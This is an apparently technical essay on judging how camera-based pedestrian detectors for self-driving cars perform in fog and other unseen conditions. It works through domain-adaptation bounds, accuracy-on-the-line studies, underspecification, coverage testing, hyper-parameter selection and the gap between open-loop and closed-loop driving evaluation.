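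$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

| Term | Meaning | What the team needs to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | The classifier's true error in clear weather | Labelled images from clear weather |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ | The largest change, between clear weather and fog, in how often two classifiers from the family disagree | Unlabelled images from both |
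| The square root | An allowance for estimating that change from *m′* images of each kind, where *d* is the family's VC dimension | Only the values of *m′*, *d* and $\delta$ |
| $\lambda$ | The lowest combined error, in clear weather plus fog, of any single classifier in the family | Labelled images from both |

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error.

1. In fog, the error of *h* is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which *h* and $h^*$ disagree.
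2. Their rate of disagreement in fog is at most their rate in clear weather plus half the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$.
3. In clear weather, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these up gives the source error, plus half the divergence, plus $\lambda$, which is the sum of the two errors of $h^*$. The square-root term accounts for estimating the divergence from a finite sample.

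A team with no images from fog can measure neither the divergence nor $\lambda$. With unlabelled fog images it could measure the divergence, but $\lambda$ also requires labels. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small $\lambda$ as the relevant case for adaptation, because there is little hope of learning the target from the source if no classifier does well in both conditions. A small $\lambda$ is plausible for light fog if people can easily find the pedestrians in the images, but in dense fog the pedestrians may not be visible to the camera. Assuming a small $\lambda$ is a judgement about fog, and the clear-weather score provides no evidence for it.

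The measurable terms are not much help either. A large network family probably contains two detectors that agree on nearly every clear image and disagree on nearly every foggy one. Half the divergence is then close to 1, or 100 percentage points, so the bound allows any miss rate. The allowance for sampling is also a problem, because with a VC dimension of one million, it takes about 670 million unlabelled images of each kind to bring it below 100 points.

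Some training methods try to shrink the divergence by making the network's internal features alike across domains. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found two ways this can fail. On a data set of coloured digits, most methods made the features alike only for the domains in the training data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, making the features alike made them worse on unseen domains.

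### Accuracy on the line

Experiments have been more encouraging than the theory. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on ordinary held-out data and on data from a different source. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. The points often fell close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}}) + b$$

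The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where differences in accuracy otherwise look small. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
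| Wildlife photographs to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with random noise | 0.44 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, changing the hyper-parameters, the length of training or the amount of data changed models' accuracy on both the original and the new data, but not the linear relationship between the two. This helps a team that can tune only on ordinary data, because a better validation score usually meant better performance on the new data too. None of these data sets comes from driving, though Miller and colleagues mention concurrent work with similar trends in object detection.

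However, the team can't use the line to predict a miss rate in fog without labelled fog images to estimate *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* is 1. A detector that misses 6% of pedestrians in clear weather misses about 15% in fog if *b* is −0.5, and about 48% if *b* is −1.5. In both cases, improving the detector in clear weather would also improve it in fog, but the team can't tell from the clear-weather scores which case applies.

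Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. In their model, each class is a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to any particular classifier's boundary, so every classifier loses accuracy in a predictable way. The theory no longer applies if the direction depends on the classifiers. A real-world change could have a similar effect if it alters a cue that most models rely on.

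#### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship in Camelyon17 between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

A higher test score can even go with worse performance elsewhere if a cue is helpful in one data source and misleading in another. Suppose most pedestrians in the training cities are on striped crossings. A detector that relies more on the stripes will score better on tests in those cities but miss more pedestrians on roads without crossings.

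Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found reversals of this kind on Camelyon17. They made 1,000 models by taking ten networks trained with different seeds and retraining the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs. For nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as ordinary accuracy rose. The range of ordinary accuracy was narrow, but the pattern became obvious when they added models trained to rely on different features. They also found reversals to varying degrees in four of five other data sets. When they pooled the networks and kept only the models trained for ten epochs, the reversal was no longer visible, which may be why earlier studies had missed it. If a team uses early stopping, the epoch with the best validation score may therefore be a poor choice for new conditions.

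Accuracy on ordinary test data can correlate well with accuracy on new data overall, yet the correlation can reverse within part of the new data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per data set and searched the new data for examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. They selected the subset using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, so the reversal isn't just due to chance in the models used for selection. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation.

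These subsets ranged from 6% of a set of sketches to 75% or more of the X-rays. They are chosen to give the worst relation the search can find, so they need not match any condition an engineer could name. The X-ray subset did contain a higher share of certain pleural conditions, but automatic descriptions of the subsets in other data sets were unreliable. The claim also became more cautious, from the preprint's abstract, where the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of mixing different examples, to the conference version's abstract, where it "can be".

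Benchmarks may also make the line look more general than it is. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading cues, and show that the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading data sets they audited show the line, so these data sets probably contain few such shifts. A model that does well on them could still fail when a misleading cue changes.

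A team with unlabelled images from fog could try to predict the detector's accuracy from its output, such as its confidence scores. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares such methods and finds that they fail on data sets where groups are defined by a strong misleading correlation. They work reasonably well without such a correlation. On the separate categories of one image set, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79. The team could therefore treat a low predicted accuracy in fog as a useful warning, but could not use a high one as evidence of safety.

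### Equal scores, different failures

The domain-adaptation bound is loose partly because a family of networks can contain detectors that agree in clear weather and disagree in fog. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that ordinary training does produce such models. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance.

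One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Case numbers from the early weeks are enough to estimate how fast infections are growing, but not to separate the effects of the transmission rate and the length of the illness. Many pairs of values for these two quantities fit the early weeks equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of pictures, varying only the seed and the way they drew the initial weights. They then stress-tested the copies on ImageNet test pictures with strong artificial corruptions added, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard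 deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test pictures, chance would account for only about 0.2 points of that variation. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also did little to predict which copies would do well on the corrupted ones, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

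Still, every kind of corruption in this table lowered the average by far more than the copies differed from each other, and overall accuracy on ObjectNet hardly depended on the seed. But copies with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes.

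Another of their experiments is closer to a problem car makers face when they change a camera. It tested ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. The copies did about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their scores varied more on a type of camera absent from training. The new camera had only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the wider variation (p = 0.007).

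These results are compatible with accuracy on the line because the two studies compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues included everything from weak models to very good ones, and a line can fit well over such a wide range even if it doesn't reliably rank models with nearly equal scores. A hyper-parameter search usually ends with a choice among candidates with nearly equal scores, where the line is least useful.

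Later work has found that other arbitrary choices matter besides the seed. Teney and colleagues found that the seed for retraining the last layer made little difference, but the seed of the original network and the number of epochs mattered more. Miller and colleagues found that strong data augmentation reduced but did not eliminate the variation on Camelyon17. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing only the seed doesn't explore every model that the procedure could produce.

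### A claim based on one held-out score

Suppose a team trains five detectors with different seeds, and each misses about 6% of pedestrians on clear-weather data. In fog, they might miss 12%, 15%, 19%, 26% and 38%. The team can't tell from the clear-weather scores that the detectors differ in fog, or which of these miss rates applies to the one it put in the car.

With little extra work, the team can compare the five detectors in conditions for which it has labelled data, such as unlit roads or heavy rain. Large differences would show that the detector's behaviour in those conditions depends partly on chance in training. Small differences would be weaker evidence, since all five detectors could rely on the same striped crossings.

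The clear-weather score is still useful for choosing a detector. A team without fog data should usually prefer the detector that misses 4% to the one that misses 8%, though this ranking doesn't give a miss rate in fog.

One final test could support a claim like this: "This version of the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians in the three cities in dry weather, provided no more than 21% of sightings are at night and the conditions by day and by night match those in the test." The claim cannot cover fog. If the team also removes fog from the ODD, the car needs a reliable way to recognise fog and stop or hand over control, and the team has to test that function too.

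## Testing on conditions withheld from training

A team cannot learn a detector's miss rate in fog from its score in clear weather, but it can measure that rate if it has some labelled fog images. If the team keeps those images out of training, the result also shows how well its method of building detectors handles a condition absent from the training data. Before withholding any data, the team needs to list the conditions the car may meet and count how many of them appear in its data.

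### Listing the conditions

The list starts from the ODD. The team turns everything that varies there into an attribute with a set of values, then tags each image with those values. Abbaspour and colleagues mention country, weather, lighting and type of road. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) also calls for the camera and other recording equipment to be as close as possible to those in the finished system. The team has to divide continuous quantities such as fog density into levels, and Hawkins and colleagues want an argument for the levels chosen. If "heavy fog" meant any visibility between 20 and 200 metres, one label would cover both easy and hopeless images.

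Combinations of conditions soon outnumber the images. The AMLAS road-sign grid covers 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which already gives 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might show, for example, that the data contain no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

Pairwise coverage is a more modest target. It requires only that every pair of values from two different attributes, such as heavy snow and a half-hidden sign, appear together in at least one image. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the general measure for combinations of *t* attributes:

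$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $|U^t|$ is the number of possible combinations and $|D^t|$ is the number that appear in the data. The road-sign grid has 1,107 pairs, and 344 well-chosen images could contain them all. For the invented pedestrian detector, whose grid has 392 cells, 56 sightings could cover all 161 pairs.

Those 56 sightings would still cover only one in seven of the full combinations. A detector might find people in heavy snow, at night or when 70% hidden, yet miss someone 70% hidden in heavy snow at night. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs expose more than 90% of software failures. That figure is for software in general and may not hold for neural networks.

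A related measure of how new a test set is is the share of its combinations that are missing from the training set. Suppose the team withholds light and heavy fog and covers everything else in training. A test set with both fog levels at every time of day and level of occlusion then contains 86 pairs, of which 30, or 35%, are new. The other 56 pair a time of day with a level of occlusion and are already in the training data.

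The order in which gaps in coverage are filled also matters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), an aviation study, first checks whether the data reflect the expected distribution of conditions, then looks for missing combinations. New data change which combinations are present, so a team that looked for missing combinations first would have to repeat that check.

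Full coverage does not show that the detector works in every condition on the list. A cell counts as covered after one sighting, and the detector may still miss half the pedestrians in it. The list also contains only attributes that somebody thought of, so a data set could cover every combination of time, weather and occlusion without including a single umbrella, wheelchair or cloud of spray from a lorry. ISO 21448 directs teams to search for such unknown scenarios, which a coverage percentage computed from the list cannot reveal.

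### Four kinds of test

| Design | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one weather, season or sensor out of training | Whether the training recipe copes with a real condition it had no data for | The condition often comes with its own streets, dates and cameras |
| Collect adverse-weather data on purpose | Performance in real bad weather | There are few images, often from a different place than the clear ones |
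| Corrupt real images or lidar scans | The effect of one change when everything else stays the same | Artificial fog may not affect the detector as real fog does |
| Simulate whole scenes | Rare or dangerous situations, as often as needed | The pedestrians and streets are artificial too |

#### Leaving a condition out

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) sets up this kind of test on K-Radar, a driving data set with real bad weather. Of the adverse types, only rain and sleet appear in training, while overcast skies, fog, light snow and heavy snow appear only in the test. Some held-out types are less new than others, since light snow resembles sleet and an overcast sky is barely adverse. A team should therefore report each type separately, because an average over all four could look acceptable even if the detector were useless in fog.

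Withholding foggy drives from training may also withhold other conditions. If all the foggy drives took place on one river road in November, the detector also gets no training on that road. To help separate the effects, the team can train a second detector, replacing some of the clear data with an equal amount of foggy data from elsewhere, and test both detectors on the same foggy images. Suppose the detector trained without fog misses 19% of pedestrians and the second misses 13%. The lack of fog in training then accounts for about six percentage points. If the miss rate in clear weather is 6%, a gap of seven points remains. Most of that gap probably comes from fog hiding people, and more foggy training data may not reduce it much.

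Results from different seasons are harder to interpret. Winter changes the daylight, the trees, the road surface and what people wear, so a poor winter score doesn't show which of these mattered. A change of sensor causes a similar problem. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) tests detectors that use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It runs detectors trained on clear-weather data, without retraining, on snowy scans from a similar sensor with 64 laser channels. A second snow data set comes from a 32-channel sensor, so the detectors first train on half of its scans, with the snow filtered out. This reduces the effect of the new sensor, but it also trains the detectors on the new location, which makes the two snow results hard to compare.

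#### Bad weather collected on purpose

Data from real fog takes a lot of driving to collect. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes the DENSE data set, which has about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe and another 1,500 from a fog chamber. ACDC is a similar collection of real driving images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

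In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving data set, and tested them on ACDC without further training. The scores below are average precision out of 100, where a box counts as correct if the area it shares with the labelled box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. YOLO11m scored highest of the five in clear weather, and Faster R-CNN is an older two-stage design.

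| Condition (test images) | YOLO11m, all classes | YOLO11m, people | Faster R-CNN, all classes | Faster R-CNN, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (3,563) | 68.2 | 63.9 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Fog (490) | 68.8 | 57.3 | 60.0 | 44.8 |
| Rain (1,661) | 51.7 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 39.2 |
| Snow (496) | 51.6 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Night (487) | 31.7 | 41.8 | 27.8 | 31.2 |

In fog, YOLO11m's score for people fell by more than six points. Its average score over cars, buses, trucks and people did not fall, mainly because the score for buses rose, and the fog images contain only 23 buses. The largest fall in the study, 91% for trucks at night, is based on 22 trucks.

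Mahin and colleagues also rank the detectors by the share of the clear-weather score that each retains. Faster R-CNN ranks first, retaining 80% compared with 75% for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m detects people better in every condition. As with the generalisation gap, a small drop can mean that the detector was worse to begin with.

The study attributes the drops in performance to the environment alone without enough evidence, because the clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, which has different roads and cameras. Scores on clear images from the ACDC roads would help to separate the effect of the weather from that of the change of data set. Each detector was also trained with a single seed, although copies trained with different seeds can differ more in new conditions than in familiar ones.

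A detector's confidence scores can be accurate even when it misses pedestrians. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct. For YOLO11m, the gap was 0.021 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, so its confidence was slightly more accurate at night, even though its detection score had halved. The measure covers only the boxes that the detector outputs, so missed pedestrians do not affect it.

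The detection threshold may not carry over to new conditions either. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, an account of work in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept the weights of the YOLOv8x detector unchanged and set its threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects. With a threshold set on clear days in the BDD100K data set, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Setting a separate threshold for each night-time condition brought misses back within 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to use. The method worked better on DAWN, a data set of daytime and other traffic scenes in bad weather, where separate thresholds met the limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the weather, and the camera-based methods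 they tried could not identify fog.

#### Artificial corruption

Developers can add fog to a clear image if they know the distance to each point. The usual formula for the brightness of a pixel *x* is

$$I(x) = J(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\big)$$

where *J* is the brightness in clear air, *d* the distance in metres, *A* the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. With $\beta = 0.05$, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast against the background, and one at 40 metres keeps 14%. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so at the same density its strength falls to 14% and 2%.

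Adding artificial fog to clear images lets the team compare the same pedestrian with and without fog. If the detector misses 120 of 2,000 sightings in the clear images and 300 in the foggy copies, different streets cannot explain the increase. Real fog may have a different effect, however. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on ACDC. The correlation was 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between changes in brightness and real night. The artificial snow had the highest correlation although it doesn't look like real snow, so a realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether a corruption makes a good test.

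Even a high correlation only helps to rank models. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) tests systems that work out a camera's own movement from its images. One of two learned systems had 18.0 metres less position error than the other in artificial rain, and 16.4 metres less on a real rainy drive. The same system also did better in artificial fog and on a real winter drive. In artificial evening light, one system was ahead by 5.5 metres, but on a real cloudy evening the other was ahead by 10.9 metres. The paper points out that changing brightness and contrast does not reproduce headlights, sensor noise, motion blur or the camera's automatic exposure. None of the artificial settings predicted the size of the real errors, and a limit on the miss rate depends on that size.

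#### Simulated scenes

In a simulator, the team controls the whole scene. *FogDrive* (2026) contains about 133,000 frames from the driving simulator CARLA, with every clear scene repeated at three densities of fog. Training on several densities worked better than training on one, and training directly on foggy images worked better than removing the fog before detection. Standard measures of image quality did not predict how well detection worked after the fog was removed.

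These comparisons are useful for choosing a design, but a score in simulated fog could overstate real-world performance if the training fog came from the same formula. The detector may have learned to undo that formula, which real fog follows only roughly. Hawkins and colleagues ask teams to identify the gaps between a simulation and the real world and to show that they don't matter for safety. They add that the simulator may need separate assurance. The most direct check is to compare simulated and real results wherever both exist. *Diffusion-Based Restoration*, for example, tests on artificially corrupted data and then on 442 real fog samples from DENSE. If simulated and real results disagree in light fog, the simulator is poor evidence about dense fog or a child running into the road.

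### Choosing hyper-parameters for a new condition

For all these tests, developers must choose which data to use when tuning the learning rate, weight decay and other hyper-parameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) drew attention to this choice in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a collection of seven image data sets that each contain several domains, such as photographs and sketches, or wildlife cameras at different locations. They trained models on all but one domain, tested them on the remaining one, and compared three ways of choosing among 20 random hyper-parameter settings. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

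The table shows the results for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. The last column is recalculated without Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted digits in which the link between colour and label varies by domain.

| Data used to choose the setting | What the choice assumes | Average accuracy | Without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 69.5% |
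| Each training domain in turn, withheld from training | All the domains are draws from one wider population | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Labelled examples from the new domain | The team has such examples | 68.9% | 70.7% |

Choosing hyper-parameters by withholding a whole domain gave worse results than ordinary validation, although it looks more like the real problem. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, and on the other data sets it averages less than a percentage point. Apart from Colored MNIST, examples from the new domain helped most with the wildlife cameras, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. None of the eight methods designed to cope with new domains beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, however the hyper-parameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its hyper-parameters.

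*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) reached a similar result with a more careful rule. The rule kept the 16 of 64 settings with the best ordinary validation scores, then picked the one that did best on withheld training domains, with a penalty for uneven results. On 14 new domains, it averaged 0.1 percentage points better than ordinary validation (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better on five domains and worse on nine, although in all 14 cases its choice had looked more robust on the withheld training domains.

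The interval is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, so the study does not show that the two approaches are equally good. Zaveri suggests several possible reasons for the lack of a clear gain. The differences among the available domains may have little to do with the next domain. Each trial model also trains on one domain fewer than the final model, so the best setting for the trials may not be the best for the final run. And a rule that picks the setting with the highest of several noisy scores will sometimes pick one that scored well by chance.

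Researchers disagree about whether to tune on data from the new condition. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) avoids it because it leaks test information, but concedes that ordinary validation may not be the best guide. *Moment Alignment* (2025) calls it the more realistic choice, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the place where it will be used. The right choice depends on what a team wants to claim. A team that tunes on fog can no longer use its fog results to show how its detector performs in a condition it never prepared for. But a team that sells a car for use in fog should prepare for it by collecting fog images, tuning on some of them and keeping others, from different drives, for the final test.

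If the fog images have no labels, the team may still be able to use them to choose a detector. *Towards Unsupervised Model Selection for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2024) proposes a label-free score for choosing among detectors adapted to new weather, and reports that the score tracks their true performance. The paper also warns that badly chosen hyper-parameters can leave an adapted detector worse than the original. If the team has no images from the new condition, ordinary validation is a sensible default. A withheld condition is then more useful for catching a setting that fails badly than for choosing between settings with similar scores.

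### Keeping a second condition for the test

Suppose the invented team trains on clear weather and rain, then uses 300 fog sightings to choose among fifty settings. If every setting truly misses 15% of pedestrians in fog and the errors are independent, the best-scoring setting will appear to miss about 10%. This selection bias is larger than before because there are fewer sightings.

Fresh fog images would correct the estimate, but the team would still have used fog to choose the setting. If the settings really differ, the team has picked the one that suits fog, perhaps because it relies less on fine detail. The fog score then shows what the team can achieve in a condition it has tuned for. To learn about a condition it has not tuned for, the team needs to test on one, such as snow, that has not influenced the weights, hyper-parameters or threshold. The team should run that test once, after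 finalising everything else.

The same applies to the selection rule. Zaveri looked at results from the new domains of two data sets while designing the rule, then froze it and tested it on two other data sets. If a team tries several ways of combining fog and rain scores and keeps the one that works best in snow, it can no longer use snow as an independent test either.

After the snow test, the team will want to add its fog and snow images to the training set, since leaving them out would make the car worse. The team will then release a different detector from the one it tested. As with cross-validation, the snow result is still evidence about the training recipe, but the new detector needs its own final test, with fresh images of fog and snow if the ODD includes them.

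### From tested conditions to unlisted ones

Suppose the recipe passes in four withheld conditions: fog, snow, heavy rain and unlit roads. This is weak evidence that it will cope with the next condition. Even if the four were a random sample of all the conditions the car might meet, the calculation behind the rule of three shows that four passes are compatible with failure in up to 53% of conditions, at 95% confidence. The team would need 29 conditions without a failure to bring that figure below 10%. The sample is also not random, because the team chose conditions that it could name and film.

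A claim about an untested condition needs an argument that the condition resembles the tested ones in whatever makes them hard for the detector. Smoke from a burning field, for example, reduces contrast with distance, as fog does. If the detector's misses in fog depend mainly on the remaining contrast, and the same relation holds in heavy rain, the team has some reason to expect it in smoke of similar density. A reviewer could challenge this argument by pointing out that smoke is darker than fog and drifts in patches.

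An artificial condition may not be the best predictor of performance in the real condition of the same name. In the comparison with ACDC, artificial frost predicted models' scores in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.35. Success in one hard condition also does not carry over to a condition that is hard for a different reason. Low sun dazzles the camera instead of dimming the scene, so the fog results are weak evidence of performance in low sun. Weather testing also does not show whether the detector will recognise a person in a carnival costume.

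## From model scores to driving on the road

Nearly every test so far has scored a model on recorded images. The car that recorded them followed its driver's path, so the model's output could not change the next image. Researchers call this open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output steers or brakes a real or simulated vehicle, so each error changes the next image.

Recorded drives contain few examples of the situations that arise when a detector misses a pedestrian in the road and the car does not brake. In a recording, the human driver brakes even if the detector misses the pedestrian, so the next frame is taken from a slowing car. If the detector controls the brakes, the car keeps its speed and is soon closer to the pedestrian than in any recorded frame.

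For a model that steers, errors can also build up. Suppose it makes a mistake with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and, in the worst case, never recovers from the first one. A mistake at step *t* of *T* then spoils all the remaining steps, so the expected number of bad steps is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

compared with $\varepsilon T$ on a recording, where every step starts from the human driver's position. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 10,000 and the model steers ten times a second, a minute of driving contains 0.06 bad steps on the recording and about 18 in the worst closed-loop case. A model that can recover does far better, but an ordinary recording can't show whether it can.

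The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop measures often penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one, and they usually leave out how other road users would react. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, on chance, and on the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking.

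### Equal miss rates, different risk

Suppose two versions of the invented detector each miss 10 of 150 sightings, or 6.7%. The car travels at 40 km/h and its camera takes ten frames per second. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then slow the car by 7 m/s every second, so it needs about 12 metres to stop.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Five pedestrians, for two frames each, about 80 m away | One pedestrian, for ten frames in a row, after stepping out 20 m ahead |
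| Distance covered during each miss | 2 m | 11 m |
| Distance left to stop | 78 m | 9 m |
| Outcome | The car stops in time | The car hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h |

Errors on the same pedestrian are correlated, so long misses like version B's are realistic, but a miss rate doesn't show whether misses are long or short.

A better measure counts the encounters in which the detector reports the pedestrian too late for the car to stop. In version B's encounter, the detector has about seven frames to report the pedestrian in time. The team can calculate this measure from recordings, but only for the speeds and paths of the recorded cars.

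### Early evidence from a simulator

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well open-loop error predicts how well a model drives. They trained 45 models to steer a car in the CARLA simulator by imitating an automated expert, which also set the speed. They then compared each model's steering error on recorded data with the share of trips it completed.

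In a new town with new weather, the correlation between squared steering error and completed trips had an absolute value of only 0.39 among the better half of the models. This rose to 0.77 when the recorded data included images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side, which show roughly the view from a car that has drifted off course. In one pair of models with similar prediction errors, the first crashed in every trial and the second completed most of them. The first model usually turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, and such brief errors hardly affect the average prediction error.

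Codevilla and colleagues also checked what would happen if a developer chose settings by the error. For six design choices in two towns, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 cases. When they measured each error relative to the correct steering angle, the model with the lowest error was the best driver in 10 of 12.

The table shows the results for regularisation. Dropout, one of the methods they tried, switches off random parts of the network during training.

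| Regularisation | Error, training town | Trips completed, training town | Error, new town | Trips completed, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dropout | 0.0007 | 76% | 0.0166 | 4% |
| Mild dropout | 0.0010 | 84% | 0.0074 | 20% |
| High dropout and data augmentation | 0.0013 | 88% | 0.0051 | 36% |
| None | 0.0014 | 92% | 0.0092 | 8% |

In the training town, the models with lower errors completed fewer trips, but in the new town, all four models followed the expected order, with lower errors matching more completed trips. Each percentage comes from 25 trips, so the gap between 76% and 92% is four trips and could be due to chance. Codevilla and colleagues didn't drive any physical cars and were unsure whether the details would carry over to them.

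### Newer benchmarks

Open-loop measures have improved since then. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop scores with results on the Bench2Drive benchmark. In Bench2Drive, a planner drives 220 short routes in CARLA among traffic that reacts to it. The benchmark's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction.

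| Open-loop measure | Planners | Rank correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recorded path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress part of the NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.83 |
| Collision part of the NAVSIM score | 8 | 0.45 |

If distance from the recorded path were a good guide, its correlation would be strongly negative. Recalculating the correlation from the seven published pairs gives about −0.14 instead of −0.36, but with so few planners neither figure is clearly different from zero.

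The NAVSIM score does much better. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the first version of NAVSIM as open-loop, because the planner plans once and gets no feedback. But NAVSIM checks whether the plan would cause a collision or take the car off the road, instead of measuring how closely it matches what the human driver did.

The correlation of 0.90 is across planners of very different quality. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, it is only 0.6. One of these five, SafeDrive, had the best collision score of all eight planners but came fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute its driving rank to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. However, they also explain that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules behind these results, so the slow-driving part of their explanation is doubtful.

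A high driving score is also weak evidence of safety. Another common set of scoring rules for the same routes multiplies the score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and by 0.7 for each penalty for driving too slowly. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compares the driving score with how accurately driving agents decide whether to stop or continue. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, at 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy, at 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, at 59.5, and a decision accuracy of 0.49, although in one test it stopped at every gap that was too narrow.

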